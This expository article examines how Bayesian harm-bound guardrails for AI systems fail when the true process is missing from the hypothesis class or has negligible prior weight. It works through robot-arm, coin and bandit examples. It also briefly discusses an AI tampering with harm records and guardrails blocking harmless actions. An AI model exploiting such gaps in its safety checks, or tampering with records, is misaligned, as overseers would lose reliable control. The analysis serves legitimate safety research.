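# Realizability and model misspecification as limits on Bayesian safety bounds

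## Bayesian learning, hypothesis classes and what realizability means

In Bayesian inference, a learner starts with a set of hypotheses about how the data arise, gives each one a weight, and shifts weight toward those that predicted the observations well. Some AI safety researchers want to build a run-time check on this method. Before an AI system acts, a program would search the hypotheses that are still plausible given the data, find the one that predicts the most harm, and treat its prediction as an upper bound on the real risk. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds of this kind.

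The proofs assume that the process generating the data is among the candidate hypotheses and has positive prior probability. This assumption is called realizability, and when it fails the model is misspecified. Real data seldom satisfy realizability, and statisticians have studied Bayesian learning without it since the 1960s. How misspecification affects safety guarantees is a newer question.

### Hypotheses, priors and one update

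A hypothesis, in what follows, is a full probability model of the observations that also gives a probability of harm in any given situation. Bengio and colleagues use the word "theory" for the same thing, and statisticians usually speak of models or parameter values. The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses to which the learner gives any weight before seeing data. Those starting weights add up to one and form the prior. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to the data that then arrived. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to one again, and the new weights are the posterior:

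$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(h)\,P(D \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(D \mid h')}$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis, $D$ is the data, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole class.

Suppose a warehouse operator wants to know how often a new robot arm drops a crate, and considers two hypotheses. Under "Low" the arm drops one crate in ten, and under "High" three in ten. The manufacturer has a good record, so the operator puts a prior weight of 0.8 on Low and 0.2 on High. The arm drops the first crate. This had probability 0.1 under Low and 0.3 under High, and multiplying by the prior weights gives 0.08 and 0.06. Dividing each by their sum, 0.14, gives a posterior of 0.57 for Low and 0.43 for High, so one accident has more than doubled the weight on High. The second crate arrives safely, which had probability 0.9 under Low and 0.7 under High, and the weights move to 0.63 and 0.37.

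If a dropped crate counts as harm, the operator can now estimate the risk for the next crate in two ways. Averaging the hypotheses by their weights gives about 17 percent. Using the worse hypothesis gives 30 percent, the cautious figure on which a safety bound relies. That bound holds if the true rate is 10 or 30 percent. But if the arm really drops half its crates, 30 percent is too low, and no amount of data will raise it, because Bayes' rule only redistributes weight within the class and can't give weight to a hypothesis that starts with none.

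### Kullback-Leibler divergence

How fast the posterior separates two hypotheses depends on how differently they predict, and the usual measure of that difference comes from a scoring rule. Charge a forecaster, for each observation, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to it. The average charge is lowest for a forecaster who uses the true distribution. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution $p$ to another distribution $q$ is the extra charge per observation, on average, for using $q$ instead:

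$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If Low is true and the operator forecasts with High, the expected extra log loss per crate is $0.1\ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.9\ln(0.9/0.7)$, or about 0.116. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not symmetric, since it is about 0.154 when High is true and the operator forecasts with Low.

The same divergence also determines the average rate of learning. Bengio and colleagues note that each independent observation raises the logarithm of the ratio between the posterior weights of the truth and a rival, on average, by exactly the divergence. A hundred crates therefore add about 11.6 to the log-odds in favour of a true Low, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by roughly 110,000. When the truth is missing from the class, the weight tends to concentrate on the best approximation, which is the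 member with the smallest divergence from the truth.

Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the forecast probability of the observed outcome goes to zero. A small change in the tails of the model, or the removal of one outlier, can therefore change the best approximation a good deal. A forecaster who gave a one-in-a-million chance to an event that then happened incurs a penalty of 13.8 from that one observation. Using High when Low is true would take about 119 crates to add the same penalty.

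### Realizability and misspecification

Jewson's definition is the standard one in statistics. A model with parameter $\theta$ is correctly specified if the data come from the distribution $p(\cdot\,;\theta^*)$ for some value $\theta^*$, and misspecified otherwise. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it models, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) define realizability in terms of the prior, which must assign the true environment nonzero probability. Game theorists, following Kalai and Lehrer, say that such a prior has a "grain of truth".

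For a finite or countable class, the two definitions agree here because the class contains only hypotheses with positive prior weight. They differ for a continuum. If the drop rate can be any number between 0 and 1, a smooth prior puts zero weight on each exact value, so theorems usually assume positive weight on every small neighbourhood of the truth instead.

Realizability requires more than a good fit. Suppose the arm drops more crates as its motor warms up. Some fixed drop rate will match the long-run average exactly, but no fixed rate is the true process, because the true rate changes over the day. A class containing only fixed rates is therefore misspecified, and the operator could check the long-run average for months without detecting it.

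Demski and Garrabrant give a general reason to expect this for an agent acting in the real world. The agent is smaller than its environment, which includes the agent itself, so it cannot hold an exact model of the whole. When several learners model one another, satisfying the realizability assumption for one can violate it for another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that enlarging one agent's class to contain the other agent's true behaviour changes the first agent's predictions and its best course of action. That course of action may now lie outside the class that the other agent started with.

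A Bayesian learner has a guarantee about prediction even if none of its hypotheses is true. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and the weights as trust. The learner's total logarithmic loss never exceeds that of any expert $h$ by more than $\log(1/P(h))$, however long the sequence and whatever produced it. An expert with a prior weight of 0.2 can therefore beat the learner by at most 1.61 over all time. This guarantee covers only predictive accuracy. Demski and Garrabrant write that without realizability, the posterior can oscillate forever and the probabilities may be badly calibrated. Estimates of even a simple mean can be arbitrarily bad, and so can estimates of hidden variables and causal structure.

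### M-closed and M-open problems

In 1994 the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith introduced terms for how much a modeller claims to know. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) defines a problem as M-closed if one of the listed models generated the data but the modeller does not know which. It defines a problem as M-open if the modeller knows that none of them did and cannot write down the one that did, perhaps for lack of time, expertise or computing power. The M-completed (or M-complete) case lies between the two. The modeller believes in a richer model but works with the list because it is easier to compute or explain.

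M-closed problems are rare outside textbooks. *Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment and selection* (Vehtari and Ojanen, 2012) gives the example of a computer simulation in which one of the candidate models generated the data. Bengio and colleagues tested their bound in such a simulation, where the true process was on the learner's list of candidates. A guardrail (a run-time check that rejects actions whose estimated harm is too high) on an AI system used in a hospital or on the internet would face an M-open problem.

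Statisticians disagree about what a prior over a list of models means when the problem is not closed, that is, when the true model is not on the list. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) notes a perceived logical tension in knowingly assigning probabilities to such a list but, like most of that literature, assumes the user is comfortable doing so. Gutierrez-Pena (2022), in conference slides on Bernardo and Smith's scheme, says that assigning probabilities to the models does not make sense in the M-completed view. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) keeps Bayes' rule but interprets it, in an M-open problem, as a principled way of finding the model whose predictions have the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the process that generated the data.

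That reinterpretation is reasonable for forecasting but less suitable for a safety bound, which uses a hypothesis only if its posterior weight is large enough. Weight is used as the test because it measures how likely a hypothesis is to be true. In an M-open problem, that probability is zero for every hypothesis on the list, and the weights rank the hypotheses by how closely they fit the data. A hypothesis that correctly predicts the danger can then be excluded because it fits slightly worse.

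### Absence, negligible weight and poor approximation

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, write that the ordinary Bayesian posterior assumes that the prior expresses the best available judgement, that the likelihood model contains the true process, and that computation is unlimited. They argue that large-scale machine learning routinely violates all three assumptions. Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025), in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification*, start from failures of these assumptions, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) finds them hard to ensure in practice, especially unlimited computation. The failures can look alike to an observer, because in each case the system approves an action that turns out to be harmful. Discussions of Bayesian safety often don't distinguish between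 the failures, although they need different remedies.

The truth may be absent from the hypothesis class, as when the arm drops half its crates but the operator has considered only drop rates of 10 and 30 percent. Jewson contrasts this misspecification with a bad prior. In the simple case of a model with finitely many parameters, the prior's influence shrinks as the sample grows, but more data generally do not fix misspecification. The operator has to change the class or find a guarantee that does not require the truth to be in it.

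The truth may also be in the class but have negligible prior weight. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a core result bounds the total prediction loss by a quantity proportional to the logarithm of one over the prior weight on the truth. Because logarithms grow slowly, a small prior weight raises this bound only modestly. Suppose Low is true but the operator gave it a prior weight of one in a billion. The log-odds against Low start at 20.7 and fall by an average of 0.116 per crate, so it takes about 180 crates to cancel the prior. However, the operator has to act during those 180 crates.

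Knoblauch and colleagues point out that the number of observations is usually fixed, and that for any fixed number, a bad enough prior can make the posterior arbitrarily inappropriate, even when the hypothesis class contains the truth. A careful, well-meaning practitioner can choose such a prior. The parameters of a neural network have no meaning an expert could hold beliefs about, so practitioners commonly give each one a standard normal prior because it is convenient to compute with, and nobody knows how much weight that prior puts near the truth.

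Poor approximation can cause errors even when the truth is in the class and has ample weight in the exact posterior. The denominator of Bayes' rule is a sum or integral over every hypothesis, which is infeasible to compute for a rich class, so programs approximate the posterior instead. Variational inference, for instance, searches a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior, but that member may put almost no weight on a hypothesis that the exact posterior would rate highly. Better algorithms and more computing power can reduce this error, but they cannot add a missing hypothesis to the class. Bengio and colleagues list both the computation needed to estimate posteriors and the effect of approximation errors among their open problems. The cases that follow concern true hypotheses that are absent from the class or have negligible weight, and they mostly assume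 an exact posterior.

### Rare events

Both failures hurt a safety bound more than they hurt ordinary prediction, because a safety bound has to be right about events that rarely appear in the data. Suppose the arm swings out of its cage once in a thousand lifts, and a rival hypothesis puts the rate at one in a hundred thousand but agrees with the truth about everything else. The divergence between them is about 0.0036 per lift, a thirtieth of the gap between Low and High. A forecaster whose score is an average would barely notice the mistake, but a safety officer who relied on the rival would understate the danger a hundredfold. The rival's logarithmic score drops sharply when the arm swings out, but there is a 61 percent chance that this never happens in 500 lifts. Each lift without a swing shifts a little weight toward the wrong hypothesis, and 500 of them multiply its odds by 1.6. A prior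 of one in a billion on the truth, which took 180 crates to overcome before, would take about 5,700 lifts here. If the arm swings out only in a situation that nobody has yet tried, the two hypotheses predict the existing data equally well, and the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value.

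## The 2025 harm bound and where it needs the true hypothesis

When the data cannot distinguish between two hypotheses, their prior weights determine which of them a safety check includes. Bengio and colleagues (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) prove two main harm bounds that depend on the true hypothesis's prior weight. The first applies to independent observations and only requires the weight to be above zero. The second also covers data influenced by the AI system's own actions, and the size of the weight determines how many hypotheses the check must include.

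Bengio and colleagues motivate both bounds with a committee whose members hold rival theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a danger that only this member predicts, whereas the committee's highest harm estimate is always at least as high as the correct member's. This argument requires the committee to include a member whose theory is correct.

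### Independent data

Proposition 3.3 assumes that the observations are independent draws from the true hypothesis $\tau^*$, that the class is countable, that its members are all different distributions, and that $P(\tau^*) > 0$. Let $f(\tau)$ be the probability of harm that a hypothesis $\tau$ gives for the proposed action in the present context, after the first $t$ observations, $Z_{1:t}$. Multiply this number by the hypothesis's posterior weight, and let $\tilde\tau$ be a hypothesis with the largest product. Then, with probability one, there is a number $N$ such that after $N$ or more observations

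$$f(\tau^*) \le f(\tilde\tau).$$

The proof is short once the truth has the largest posterior weight:

$$P(\tau^* \mid Z_{1:t})\,f(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau \mid Z_{1:t})\,f(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tau^* \mid Z_{1:t})\,f(\tau^*).$$

The left inequality holds because no hypothesis has more weight than the true one, and the right inequality holds because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product. Dividing by the true hypothesis's weight gives the bound.

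Bengio and colleagues use Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem to show that the posterior converges to the true hypothesis. The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior, and it guarantees convergence except on a set of hypotheses with total prior probability zero. In a countable class, that set can contain only hypotheses with zero prior weight. This is the step that requires realizability, because convergence is guaranteed only if the true hypothesis has positive weight.

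The theorem gives no value for $N$, and the bound can be wrong before $N$. In the robot arm example, if the prior weight is 0.8 on Low (one dropped crate in ten) and 0.2 on High (three in ten), and High is true, the products before any data are 0.08 for Low and 0.06 for High. The check therefore reports a risk of 10 percent when the real risk is 30 percent. After one dropped crate, the products are 0.057 and 0.129, and the check reports 30 percent. An operator who doesn't know which hypothesis is true cannot tell whether $N$ has passed.

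### How far the posterior on the truth can fall

An AI system that acts also changes what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. In this setting Bengio and colleagues no longer claim that the truth ends up with the most weight. They limit how much weight it can lose. Write $i^*$ for the true hypothesis's place in the list. Proposition 4.2 limits the chance that the truth's posterior weight ever drops below a fraction $\delta$ of its prior weight, whatever positive number $\delta$ one chooses:

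$$\Pr\big(\text{for some } t,\; P(i^* \mid Z_{1:t}) < \delta\, P(i^*)\big) \le \delta.$$

If a true hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.2, there is therefore at most a 1 percent chance that its posterior weight ever falls below 0.002, however long the system runs.

The derivation follows the inverse of the truth's posterior weight, $W_t = 1/P(i^* \mid Z_{1:t})$, which rises as the truth loses weight. Let $p^*(z)$ be the probability that the truth gives to the next observation being $z$, given the data so far, and let $m(z)$ be the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the current posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies the truth's weight by $p^*/m$, so

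$$W_{t+1} = W_t \,\frac{m(Z_{t+1})}{p^*(Z_{t+1})}.$$

Now average over the next observation. If the truth generates the data, the value $z$ occurs with probability $p^*(z)$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1} \mid Z_{1:t}] = W_t \sum_{z:\,p^*(z)>0} p^*(z)\,\frac{m(z)}{p^*(z)} = W_t \sum_{z:\,p^*(z)>0} m(z) \le W_t.$$

The two copies of $p^*(z)$ cancel, leaving a sum of probabilities that is at most one. (For continuous observations, integrals replace the sums.) A process like $W_t$, whose expected next value never exceeds its present value, is called a supermartingale. If Low is the true hypothesis in the crate example, $W_0$ is 1/0.8, or 1.25. A dropped crate raises it to 1.75 with probability 0.1, and a safe one lowers it to about 1.194 with probability 0.9, so the expected value stays at 1.25.

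The last step is Ville's inequality. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) presents it as a sequential counterpart of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once. The chance that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price that never rises on average. If the price reached $1/\delta$ times its starting value more than a fraction $\delta$ of the time, an investor could expect a profit by buying at the start and selling when it did.

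Since $W_t$ starts at $1/P(i^*)$, the chance that it ever reaches $1/(\delta P(i^*))$ is at most $\delta$, which is Proposition 4.2. The size of the true hypothesis's prior weight, $P(i^*)$, matters here because it sets the starting value, whereas the supermartingale step needs only that the weight is positive.

No general argument can improve the limit much. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the first observation is a 1 with probability $\delta$ under the true hypothesis and with probability 1 under a rival, and the two hypotheses make the same predictions afterwards. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a prior weight of 0.001 on the true hypothesis, there is a 1 percent chance that the first observation cuts this weight to about 0.00001, and no later data can restore it.

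### From posterior weight to a harm bound

To turn this into a harm bound, the guardrail must check every hypothesis that might be true. To build the plausible set, it ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01 and a plausibility threshold $\alpha$ of 0.05, it keeps the first three. For any threshold between zero and one, the set is finite and contains the top-ranked hypothesis.

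Any hypothesis with posterior weight of at least $\alpha$ belongs to the set, because the combined weight never exceeds one. Proposition 4.2 therefore keeps the truth in the set at all times, with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$. Proposition 4.5 adds that under the same condition, for all times and all contexts,

$$f_t(\tau^*) \le \max_{i \in \text{plausible set}} f_t(\tau_i),$$

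where $f_t(\tau)$ is the probability of harm that $\tau$ gives at time $t$. This follows at once, because the truth's own harm estimate is among those over which the guardrail takes the maximum. Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that needs no plausible set. It takes the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability and divides it by $\delta P(i^*)$, which can give a figure far above 100 percent.

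The plausible set comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which presents a system that imitates a human demonstrator. In that paper's version of the theorem, the true model of the demonstrator always stays in the set with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is the true model's prior weight.

### Data from outside the class

If the real process is outside the class, there is no $i^*$ and no finite $W_0$. One could run the proof for the best approximation instead, but the expected factor by which $W_t$ changes is then the sum of $p_0(z)\,m(z)/p_h(z)$, where $p_0$ is the real distribution and $p_h$ is the best approximation. Here $p_0$ and $p_h$ no longer cancel, so the sum can exceed one.

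Suppose the arm drops one crate in five. High is then slightly closer to the truth than Low in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The average ratio of Low's likelihood to High's is $0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.8 \times \tfrac{9}{7}$, or about 1.095 per crate, so the supermartingale property fails for High. The posterior still concentrates on High in the long run, but High's probability can fall much further before then. The chance that High's odds against Low ever drop to a hundredth of their starting value is about 53 percent, whereas it would be at most 1 percent if High were true. The plausible set can lose High during such a drop, and Low's remaining estimate of 10 percent is half the true risk.

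Universal inference, a related statistical method, has the same weakness. It fits a distribution to one half of the data, then keeps every distribution in the model whose likelihood on the other half is at least $\alpha$ times that of the fitted one. Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2023), in *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models*, note that this set is guaranteed to contain the truth when the model is correctly specified. Under misspecification, it has no guaranteed coverage of the best approximation unless the model is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, a condition they call stringent.

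The best approximation may stay in the plausible set and still fail to bound the harm. When the arm drops half its crates, High is still the best approximation, and the average likelihood ratio of Low to High is 0.81, so the supermartingale argument works for High. But the guardrail's bound of 30 percent is below the true 50 percent. Proposition 4.5 requires the plausible set to contain a hypothesis whose harm estimate is at least as high as the true probability, and the proof uses the true hypothesis for this.

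Faulty records of harm can also break the proof, even if the right hypothesis is in the class and has ample weight. Bengio and colleagues compare one hypothesis about when harm occurs with another about when harm is recorded. While the recording works, the two make the same predictions and the ratio of their weights stays constant. If the recording fails, the data come from the second hypothesis, and the first loses weight in expectation, perhaps dramatically. Bengio and colleagues propose preventing the first recording failure. With a small enough $\alpha$, both hypotheses are very likely to remain in the plausible set until that failure, so the system can avoid tampering with the records if the first hypothesis treats tampering as harm.

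### A small and unknown prior weight

If the truth is in the class but has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, and $\delta = 0.01$, Proposition 4.5 requires $\alpha$ to be below about $8 \times 10^{-33}$. Such a small prior weight is not unusual. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a class of computer programs with prior weights proportional to $2^{-\text{length}}$, in which a 100-bit program has a weight of roughly $2^{-100}$. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, and a realistic model of a hospital or a factory would be far longer.

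The learner's total excess log loss is at most 69.3 here, a modest limit because it depends only on the logarithm of the prior weight. But the threshold $\alpha$ has to shrink in proportion to the weight itself.

A lower threshold makes the guardrail more cautious because it keeps more hypotheses in the plausible set, and a single hypothesis that predicts harm can block an action. If Low is true and $\alpha$ is 0.001, High drops out of the set after about 50 crates on average. With $\alpha$ at $8 \times 10^{-33}$, it takes about 620. A guardrail with a limit of 20 percent would refuse every lift until High drops out, so the crates would have to come from supervised operation.

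A tiny threshold can work when the data separate the hypotheses quickly. Cohen and colleagues ran their imitator with a threshold of $10^{-14}$ and about half a million models of the demonstrator, including the true one. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator queried the demonstrator about 487 times per run. The models in this toy problem differed in how often they predicted the demonstrator would make certain choices, and repeated observation reveals those frequencies.

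A rival hypothesis that predicts disaster only in an untried situation is never ruled out this way. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, because some simple hypotheses may fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They suggest a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour could help.

The user also doesn't know $P(i^*)$. A user who assumes it is at least $10^{-4}$ and sets $\alpha$ just below $10^{-6}$ has the promised 99 percent guarantee if the assumption is right. If the real weight is $10^{-9}$, the theorem guarantees nothing, and the guardrail's output doesn't show this. Cohen and colleagues write that they cannot offer general guidance on estimating the weight because it depends entirely on the prior.

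The paper suggests raising the prior weight on the true hypothesis by first collecting observations under supervision, then using the posterior as the new prior. If half the hypotheses confidently predict one action and half another, a single observation may nearly double that weight. But if each rival hypothesis disagrees with the true one only once, and each at a different step, the weight rises very slowly. Hypotheses about rare accidents are closer to the second case because they differ mainly on events that early data seldom contain.

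One can also avoid estimating $P(i^*)$ by keeping every hypothesis whose posterior weight is above $\delta$ times its own prior weight, because Proposition 4.2 compares the true hypothesis's posterior with its own prior. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) uses a set of this kind to estimate how many balls of each colour an urn contains. The set contains the true numbers at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$ for any prior that gives every possibility some weight, although a badly placed prior makes the set wider.

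Realizability is easy to satisfy for an urn of known size, because one can list every possible set of contents. Being this inclusive has a drawback in a safety problem, because even the most far-fetched hypothesis stays in the set until the data count against it. If the class contains, for every untried action, some hypothesis that predicts disaster, the bound for all those actions is close to 100 percent. The threshold $\alpha$ avoids this by excluding hypotheses with very low weight, but it may also exclude the true one.

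### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, a standard toy problem called a bandit. Each arm has a known list of ten features, each present or absent. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features earn reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. Each reward also includes random noise. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, but the machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold. The threshold is approximately the best arm's mean reward, averaged over many random machines. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

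The agent gives equal prior weight to each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible hidden lists. Bengio and colleagues compared guardrails based on Propositions 3.3 and 4.5 with one that averages the harm estimates over the posterior and one that knows the true hidden list. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

With $\alpha$ close to zero, the Proposition 4.5 guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to one, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. Intermediate values gave results similar to averaging over the posterior, with sometimes more and sometimes fewer explosions. The Proposition 3.3 guardrail was about as cautious as the Proposition 4.5 guardrail with a low $\alpha$, although the data were not independent. Even the guardrail that used the true hypothesis had many explosions when it allowed a 10 percent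 risk per step, since taking that risk 25 times gives a 93 percent chance of an explosion.

In a separate test without rejections or explosions, Bengio and colleagues measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true harm probability. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least $1 - \alpha/P(v^*)$, where $v^*$ is the true hidden list. Here $P(v^*) = 1/1024$, so the guaranteed frequency is about 90 percent for $\alpha = 0.0001$ but falls to zero at $\alpha = 1/1024$, just under 0.001. For larger $\alpha$, the observed frequency was well above the guaranteed one, mostly because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of one half, the bound was usually too low when $\alpha$ was large.

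The true list was always among the 1,024 candidates, and its prior weight was known and not especially small. The experiment therefore cannot test cases where the true list is missing from the class or where the user overestimates the true list's prior weight. It also cannot show how the guardrail handles a danger that ordinary data contain no information about, because harm in this game is a very high reward and every observed reward is evidence about it.

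### Closest hypotheses and partial hypotheses

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge these requirements, noting that their proof for independent data relies on a countable class and that convergence is a delicate problem in uncountable ones. An appendix gives an example in which the prior gives the true process no weight and the posterior swings forever between two wrong hypotheses. In a blog post about the paper, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio says the results assume "a sufficiently broad prior".

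Bengio and colleagues remark that if the truth is outside the class, one can replace it in the convergence theorem with the set of hypotheses closest to it in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The combined posterior weight of this set then tends to one. A later regression experiment tests this remark. Even where the remark holds, it concerns posterior weight, not harm. If a single hypothesis is closest, the argument for Proposition 3.3 gives an upper bound on the harm that hypothesis predicts, but the example of the arm that drops half its crates shows how far this prediction can be from the real risk. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible, but do not prove, that an imitator will seldom cause a certain bad event if the best approximation of the demonstrator seldom causes it.

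Bengio and colleagues also suggest no longer requiring hypotheses to describe everything. A complete explanation of the data is usually too large to compute with, and people facing a risky decision tend to think through short stories about what could go wrong. A bound based on such partial explanations might not need prior weight on a single model that gets the whole world right. The 2025 paper lists this as an open problem and proves no such bound. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead state safety relative to the posterior, not the true process, but they acknowledge that the posterior can be mistaken under misspecification or a bad prior.

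## A coin whose true bias is not among the hypotheses

The harm bound can fail even for a single coin. Suppose that heads counts as harm and the coin is fair, so the true risk of each toss is 50 percent. The learner has only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.7, and gives each a prior weight of one half. While the 0.7 hypothesis remains in the plausible set, the guardrail's bound is 70 percent, which is above the true risk. But the 0.4 hypothesis fits a fair coin better, and after enough tosses it is the only one left in the set. The bound is then 40 percent, which is below the true risk.

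### How the bound falls to 40 percent

Each tail doubles the odds in favour of 0.4, because tails had probability 0.6 under that hypothesis and 0.3 under the other. Each head multiplies the odds by 4/7. On a log scale, a tail adds 0.693 and a head subtracts 0.560, so with a fair coin the log odds for 0.4 rise by about 0.067 per toss on average. The difference between the two Kullback-Leibler divergences gives the same figure:

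$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(0.5 \,\|\, 0.4) \approx 0.020, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(0.5 \,\|\, 0.7) \approx 0.087.$$

These are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

With a plausibility threshold $\alpha$ of 0.001, the 0.7 hypothesis stays in the plausible set until the odds against it exceed 999 to 1, a log odds of 6.9. The average log odds pass this level at toss 104, and the bound falls to 40 percent. Suppose the guardrail rejects any toss whose bound is above 45 percent. It has rejected every toss until now, so the data must have come from supervised operation, but it now starts approving them.

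Single runs vary widely around this average. Ten tails in a row at the start are enough to remove the 0.7 hypothesis from the set, and a later run of heads can return it. The hypothesis still has a 3 percent chance of being in the set at toss 500, but only about a 0.1 percent chance by toss 1,000. Lowering $\alpha$ to one in a million delays the average crossing only to toss 207. Tempering the posterior, which gives the data less weight, would also delay the crossing but would not change which hypothesis ends up with the most weight.

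The bound that Bengio and colleagues prove for independent data fails sooner. It uses the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. The 0.4 hypothesis has the largest product once the odds in its favour exceed 7 to 4, and the average log odds reach that point at the ninth toss.

The bound can also fail for a biased coin. The posterior moves toward 0.4 whenever the true chance of heads is below about 0.553, where the two divergences are equal. The bound therefore ends up too low for any true value between 0.4 and 0.553, by as much as 15 percentage points. Between 0.553 and 0.7, the posterior moves toward the higher hypothesis and the bound holds, but it fails again above 0.7.

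### Checking the model

An operator who tests the 0.4 hypothesis against the data would typically find strong evidence of the mistake only after the bound has failed, even if the test's designer knows that the coin may be fair. The log odds for a fair coin against 0.4 grow by 0.020 per toss on average, so the odds take about 340 tosses to reach 1,000 to 1. At toss 104, when the bound typically fails, they are only about 8 to 1. Between then and toss 340, the guardrail with the 45 percent limit would approve about 235 tosses, and roughly half of them would cause harm.

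The high threshold of 1,000 to 1 lets the operator check the result after every toss with little risk of a false alarm. If the true bias is 0.4, then by Ville's inequality there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that these odds ever reach 1,000 to 1. A test run only once, at a time fixed in advance, is quicker. With the same false-alarm rate, it has an even chance of detecting the fair coin after about 230 tosses. If the operator accepts one false alarm in 40, about 92 tosses are enough, slightly fewer than it takes for the bound to fail. But a system that ran thousands of tests with that false-alarm rate would raise many false alarms.

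The test is also weakest in the runs where the bound fails first. At toss 50, the 0.7 hypothesis is outside the plausible set if at most 22 tosses have landed heads, which happens with a fair coin 24 percent of the time. The expected number of heads under the 0.4 hypothesis is 20, so seeing 22 gives little reason to doubt it.

An operator who thinks of testing for a fair coin could add the fair-coin hypothesis to the class. The guardrail would then use it from the first toss, without waiting for proof that it is better than the 0.4 hypothesis. Detecting a misfit that nobody has thought of is harder.

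*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a warning sign that does not require a specific alternative. Under some conditions on the prior, a Bayesian who trusts the model expects the posterior to concentrate very fast, so a posterior that stays spread out at many sample sizes is evidence that something is wrong. The coin gives only a faint signal. If 0.4 were true, the average log odds would pass the threshold at toss 36 instead of toss 104, so the posterior concentrates about three times more slowly than it should. But it still concentrates, and then looks just like the posterior of a learner who has found the truth.

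An analyst can do a sensitivity analysis before seeing any data, by changing the model slightly and checking whether the conclusions change. Jewson writes that if they change a lot, the analyst has to review the model, though formal analyses of this sort are rare. Here, replacing 0.4 with 0.5 would raise the eventual bound from 40 to 50 percent. The operator would learn that the bound depends heavily on the choice of hypotheses, but not which choice is right.

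### Berk's theorem and the case of a tie

The coin is an instance of a general result by Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Let the observations be independent draws from a distribution $p_0$ that may lie outside the class, and let $\Theta^*$ be the set of parameter values whose distributions have the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from $p_0$. Under regularity conditions, the posterior weight of any neighbourhood $U$ of this set tends to one:

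$$P(\theta \in U \mid Z_{1:n}) \to 1.$$

Berk calls the set on which the posterior concentrates the asymptotic carrier. It depends on the model, where the prior puts its weight, and the actual distribution of the data. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) points out that Berk had already noted the set's connection with Kullback-Leibler divergence, and that for many well-behaved distributions the set contains a single point.

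With two hypotheses, the law of large numbers is all one needs. The log-likelihood ratio is a sum of independent terms, so its average per observation converges to its expected value:

$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{P(h_1 \mid Z_{1:n})}{P(h_2 \mid Z_{1:n})} \;\to\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, h_2) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, h_1).$$

The prior odds add a constant, which tends to zero when divided by $n$ as $n$ grows. If the right-hand side is positive, the posterior odds in favor of $h_1$ grow exponentially with $n$, regardless of what either hypothesis predicts about harm.

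When the two divergences are equal, the right-hand side is zero and the theorem does not determine which hypothesis will have the higher posterior probability. Berk gives an example in which the posterior never converges to a limiting distribution over the carrier. A fair coin with the hypotheses 0.25 and 0.75 also behaves this way. Each head adds $\ln 3$ to the log odds for 0.75 and each tail subtracts $\ln 3$, so the log odds follow a random walk with no drift. Such a walk rises above and falls below every level infinitely often, so the learner alternates forever between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

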